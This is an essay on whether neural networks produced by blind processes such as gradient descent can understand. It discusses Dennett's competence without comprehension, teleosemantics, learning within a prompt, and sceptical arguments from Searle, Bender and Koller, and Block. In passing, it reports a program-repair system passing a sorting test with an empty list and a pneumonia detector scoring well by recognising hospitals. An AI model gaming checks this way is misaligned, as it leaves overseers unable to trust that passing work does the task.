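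An extra premise could link a blind origin to a lack of understanding. One candidate is that understanding can come only from something that already understands. Another is a rule of caution, that nobody should assume comprehension where something simpler explains the competence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the first idea for much of his career but had some sympathy for the second. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he recommends taking as the null hypothesis that animals lack human-level comprehension. But evidence can overturn a null hypothesis, so someone still has to examine the animal or the network.

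### Competence without comprehension

Dennett took his central idea from Robert MacKenzie, a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one can make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how. In *Darwin’s “Strange Inversion of Reasoning”* (2009), Dennett accepts this description and adds a parallel from Alan Turing. Before Turing, computers were people, many with degrees in mathematics. Turing split their work into steps so simple that none required any understanding. People easily confuse 99999999999 with 9999999999, but a machine can compare them by crossing off one digit from each until one number runs out. It can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is, which Dennett calls competence without comprehension.

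Dennett also argues that reasons can exist without anyone having them, and he calls these free-floating rationales. A caddis fly larva catches food in water with a sieve that looks much like a lobster trap. There are good reasons for the shape of both. Trap-makers have understood and discussed most of the reasons for the trap's shape, but neither the larva's brain nor natural selection represents the reasons for the sieve's. A cuckoo chick likewise gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, without knowing why this helps. Ofria's programs that evolved to "play dead" are a digital example, because none of them represented the reason for stopping.

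In the interview *Our Brains, Our Selves* (Tufts Now, 2020), Dennett compares an Australian termite castle with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. The two look alike, but Gaudí had a plan and gave orders, whereas the termites have no leader. *Why Are There Minds* (Tufts Now, 2017) quotes him as saying that there is "no architect termite".

Dennett also says that Gaudí's brain is itself rather like a termite colony, because it consists of neurons that are each more clueless than a termite. Parts that understand nothing can therefore make up an architect, and Gaudí differs from the colony in how the parts work together. So neural networks don't necessarily belong with the termites.

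### Understanding by degrees

If comprehension comes from parts that lack it, there may be no point at which it suddenly appears. Dennett argues in *‘A Perfect and Beautiful Machine’* (2012) that a computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds on command. Several levels up, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Each level is built from the one below, which doesn't need to understand its role. People are on the same scale. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says that he sorta understands E = mc².

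Dennett adds that denying all comprehension sounds less convincing as competence grows. Living cells are made of nonliving molecules, and nobody now thinks digestion or growth needs an ingredient that is already alive. He asks why comprehension should be the only exception.

This is a good argument that machines could understand, but it doesn't show how much any particular machine understands. "Sorta" applies to a pocket calculator as well as to a language model. Dennett's 2018 comment offers some points of comparison. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first tests its options on an internal model. A rat that falls ill after eating may use a simple association with smell to avoid the same food from then on. It behaves as if it had updated a model,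 but experimenters can easily fool it because it relies on the smell. Dennett calls this a simpler substitute for a more comprehending model. His comparisons suggest the same kind of test that researchers use on networks, in which they break the link between a cue and what it usually indicates.

Dennett himself was doubtful about deep learning. In the 2020 interview, he said it was producing "tissues" that could gather, sort and discriminate information, not a reflective agent that meant what it said. But he objected to the systems' design, not to their blind origin.

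### Human brains

Natural selection is also blind, and it produced the human brain. If a blind origin ruled out understanding, people would not understand anything. Anyone who thinks that people understand some things must therefore accept that a blind process can produce something that understands.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses a similar thought to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that if unguided evolution produced the human mind, the mind's beliefs are probably unreliable, including the belief in unguided evolution. Dennett replies that selection produces organs that work well, such as hearts, and that researchers have independently measured the accuracy of eyes and ears. Animals that perceive their surroundings correctly usually fare better than those that don't. The same reasoning applies to networks when a high score depends on getting something right. In both cases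 it is limited by what is being selected for. Eagles and rabbits have very different eyes because they have different needs, and a pneumonia detector can score well by recognising which hospital a scan came from.

The parallel with brains is incomplete, because much of human understanding comes from learning, language and culture. The physicist Roger Penrose doubted that natural selection alone could produce conscious judgements about whether an algorithm is valid. Dennett agrees that a single round of selection probably could not, but points out that evolution also produced learning, language and culture, which continue the search. A sceptic could say that understanding arises only at these later stages.

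Language models inherit a great deal of culture through their training text. It is less clear whether they also inherit comprehension, since Dennett notes that people often pass on formulas and techniques they don't really understand. The example of the brain shows that a blind origin isn't enough reason to deny understanding, but it isn't evidence that any network understands.

### When selection gives a state its meaning

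On one family of theories, a history of selection supports the view that a network understands what it does. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed versions of teleosemantics, which explains what an internal state represents by the function it acquired. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait persisted. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but they persisted because pumping kept animals alive, so pumping is their function.

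Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution favoured these neurons because their activity carried information about real edges, so their function is to detect edges. When a drawing makes them respond where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene, whereas a mere correlation can't be wrong in this way. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, considers the explanation of error an advantage of theories that explain content by such functions, but notes the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts.

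Whether gradient descent qualifies depends partly on what counts as selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually mean natural selection "or some other similar process". Coelho Mollo and Millière count training as selection through learning. Anyone who requires a population of competing variants will disagree, since gradient descent changes a single network instead of selecting among several. By that standard, evolution strategies would not clearly qualify either, because they never keep the variants they score.

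The broader reading seems better. A function depends on a state persisting because of its effects, and this can happen inside one network, as it did when the trigonometric method displaced the memorised answers. Dretske also held that an individual's learning can create functions. The strict reading oddly implies that if mutation and gradient descent arrived at identical weights, the same internal state could represent something in one network and nothing in the other.

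### Selected for tracking the world, or the text?

It is harder to say what training gave the states the function of representing. The pretraining loss depends only on the next token, so the states may represent only patterns in text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the immediate function is prediction, but argue that an internal state can help with prediction by tracking the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. The network trained on Othello moves kept track of the board in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that pretraining probably leads networks to track the world only in limited domains, because ordinary text follows much looser rules than a game does.

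Their main argument concerns later training. Suppose judges prefer the more accurate of two answers, and training makes such answers more likely. The internal states that help produce accurate answers then persist because they carry information about the facts. This doesn't require the model to always be right, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that pretrained features represent which words occur together and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly argues that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to find food and escape danger, and that it loses this credibility when the test is whether language is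 adequate.

If all the raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, training will favour "Sydney", and a state that tracks the raters' beliefs will score better than one that tracks the fact. Where the raters are right, the two states will score the same. The objection is therefore strong for answers that people judge by what they already believe. It is weaker when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a program, because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's belief. Even then, the function may be to pass the check rather than to do the task, as when an empty list passed GenProg's sorting test.

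An indirect connection to the world, through other people, may still be enough for words to have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can still think about it because they learned the word from others. In Cojocariu's view, language coordinates with a connection to the environment that basic minds already have, rather than creating one. People who learn about uranium from a book have that connection, while a model trained only on text does not. The disagreement is over whether every user of a word needs such a connection, or only the first.

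Teleosemantics also has a well-known problem with accidents. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses an imaginary man who forms by chance in a swamp. He has no history of selection, so on a strict version of the theory his thoughts mean nothing, however normal he seems. Guess and check could in principle produce a similar case, if its first random draw happened to match a trained network weight for weight. The two networks would give the same answers in the same way, so it would be strange if only one of them represented anything. Dropping the historical condition avoids this result, but then meaning no longer comes from a history of selection.

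Representation also differs from understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière think meaningful internal states probably aren't enough for understanding. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system may not need states directed at the world in order to understand. A teleosemantic conclusion about gradient descent therefore bears on what a network's states mean, but doesn't settle whether the network understands.

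### Learning within a conversation

The origin argument assumes that any understanding would have to arise during training. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman compares training to the evolution of a species, and learning from a prompt to the learning of an individual. Training takes enormous amounts of data, absorbs new things slowly and can wipe out old skills. A finished model, by contrast, can pick up a new skill from an explanation or a few examples, much as a person does. Buckman's comparison reverses the one CuriousApe11 made on LessWrong, which likens gradient descent to an animal's learning during its lifetime.

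Learning from a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the trained network must already contain a mechanism for it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a simple one, the induction head. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later. An early component has marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". A later component finds the word with that mark and makes "Jordan" the likely continuation. The same mechanism can repeat a random sequence that wasn't in the model's training data, so it doesn't depend on stored facts about basketball players.

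Copying a pattern is far from understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite more ambitious work by von Oswald and colleagues, in which networks trained to predict sequences came to carry out a form of gradient descent while processing their input. This would support Buckman's comparison, but a critic could also repeat the origin argument about this inner procedure, which might be as blind as the training that produced it.

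Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallized understanding, which training leaves fixed in the weights, from fluid understanding, which a model develops when it meets a new problem. A common test of fluid understanding is to work out, from a few pairs of coloured grids, the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be that blue pixels fall until they hit a red one. In 2025 Beckmann and Queloz wrote that language models typically found such puzzles harder than people did.

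Buckman admits that his comparison is imperfect. Language models have more weights than human DNA has information, and a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn baby. A person also keeps what they learn, while a model with fixed weights loses it when the conversation ends, unless someone stores the text. But the comparison still weakens the origin argument. If a model works out a new rule from a prompt, it finds that rule through a different process from the one that set its weights, and the quality of each process has to be judged separately.

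### What the sceptics require

Many sceptics do not rely on a blind origin. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies. Searle concludes that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. His argument is the same whether a genius wrote the rulebook or a blind search found it. Interpretability research can't refute this argument either, since every circuit it discovers is just more symbol manipulation.

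Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the statistics of their messages and eventually replies in place of one of them. It has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing, except to the person who reads them. The octopus lacks contact with the world the messages describe, and more contact might fix this. Ned Block's imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a huge table. It shows that intelligent behaviour is not enough, but doesn't rule out that the right internal structure would be.

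Dissections of networks count against the claim that they are all Blockheads. They bear on the octopus argument only if they reveal states that track something outside the text, and they don't bear on Searle's argument at all. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (2022) calls the view that computers can have only syntax the most extreme one, and asks on what basis people can keep denying understanding to systems with rich internal representations. Searle could answer that his basis hasn't changed, because he never took such representations to be enough, but then no test of a computer program could prove him wrong.

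Other sceptics want a system to have beliefs and goals of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. They treat dispositions to act as a separate requirement for beliefs, desires and intentions. A system could therefore represent the facts well and still lack what Dennett found missing, an agent that means what it says.

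In a 2023 survey, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reported a poll in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether models form concepts like those behind human understanding, or whether vast numbers of statistical correlations could serve the same purpose. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would explain why new results seldom settle them.

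### Criteria that come in grades

Beckmann and Queloz try to replace the yes-or-no question with criteria that researchers can check. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

At the first level, a model has a concept if one internal feature responds to the same thing in many forms. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses are only to that bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature affects what the model writes.

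The second level is a grasp of facts about the current state of the world, such as the Othello network's grasp of its board. Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that finding the board in the network doesn't show understanding, because an informed observer can also find jet streams in a climate model, which has no variable for them and which nobody thinks understands them. They reply that simple probes can read the board from the network, and that the predicted moves depend on this representation. Near the end of a game, however, the network seems to rely less on the board and more on simpler rules.

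The third level is a grasp of a principle that unites many facts. Their main example is the modular addition network's trigonometric method.

The last example raises a problem, because a pocket calculator also has a compact method for addition, yet few people would say it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its method, whereas an engineer designed the calculator's. But then origin matters after all, and the network's blind training counts in its favour. The alternative is to agree with Dennett that both understand addition in a very limited sense, and to attribute fuller understanding only to systems that can also connect addition to other things. Llama's use of the same neurons for sums and months is a small step towards this.

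Beckmann and Queloz's criteria also apply to individual mechanisms rather than whole models. They describe a "motley mix" in which memorised fragments, rough rules and general methods work on the same problem in parallel. Whether a model understands a sum therefore depends on which mechanism produces the answer, so it can understand one sum and only recall another.

By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that had been open for decades. This counts heavily against the view that language models only match word statistics or recombine memorised text, and against the claim that their understanding is entirely crystallized. It also challenges Penrose's doubt about blind processes and mathematical judgement, though not the part about consciousness. Searle's position is unaffected because it never depended on performance. The proofs also do little to settle the dispute over contact with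 the world, since pure mathematics doesn't require having seen physical objects.
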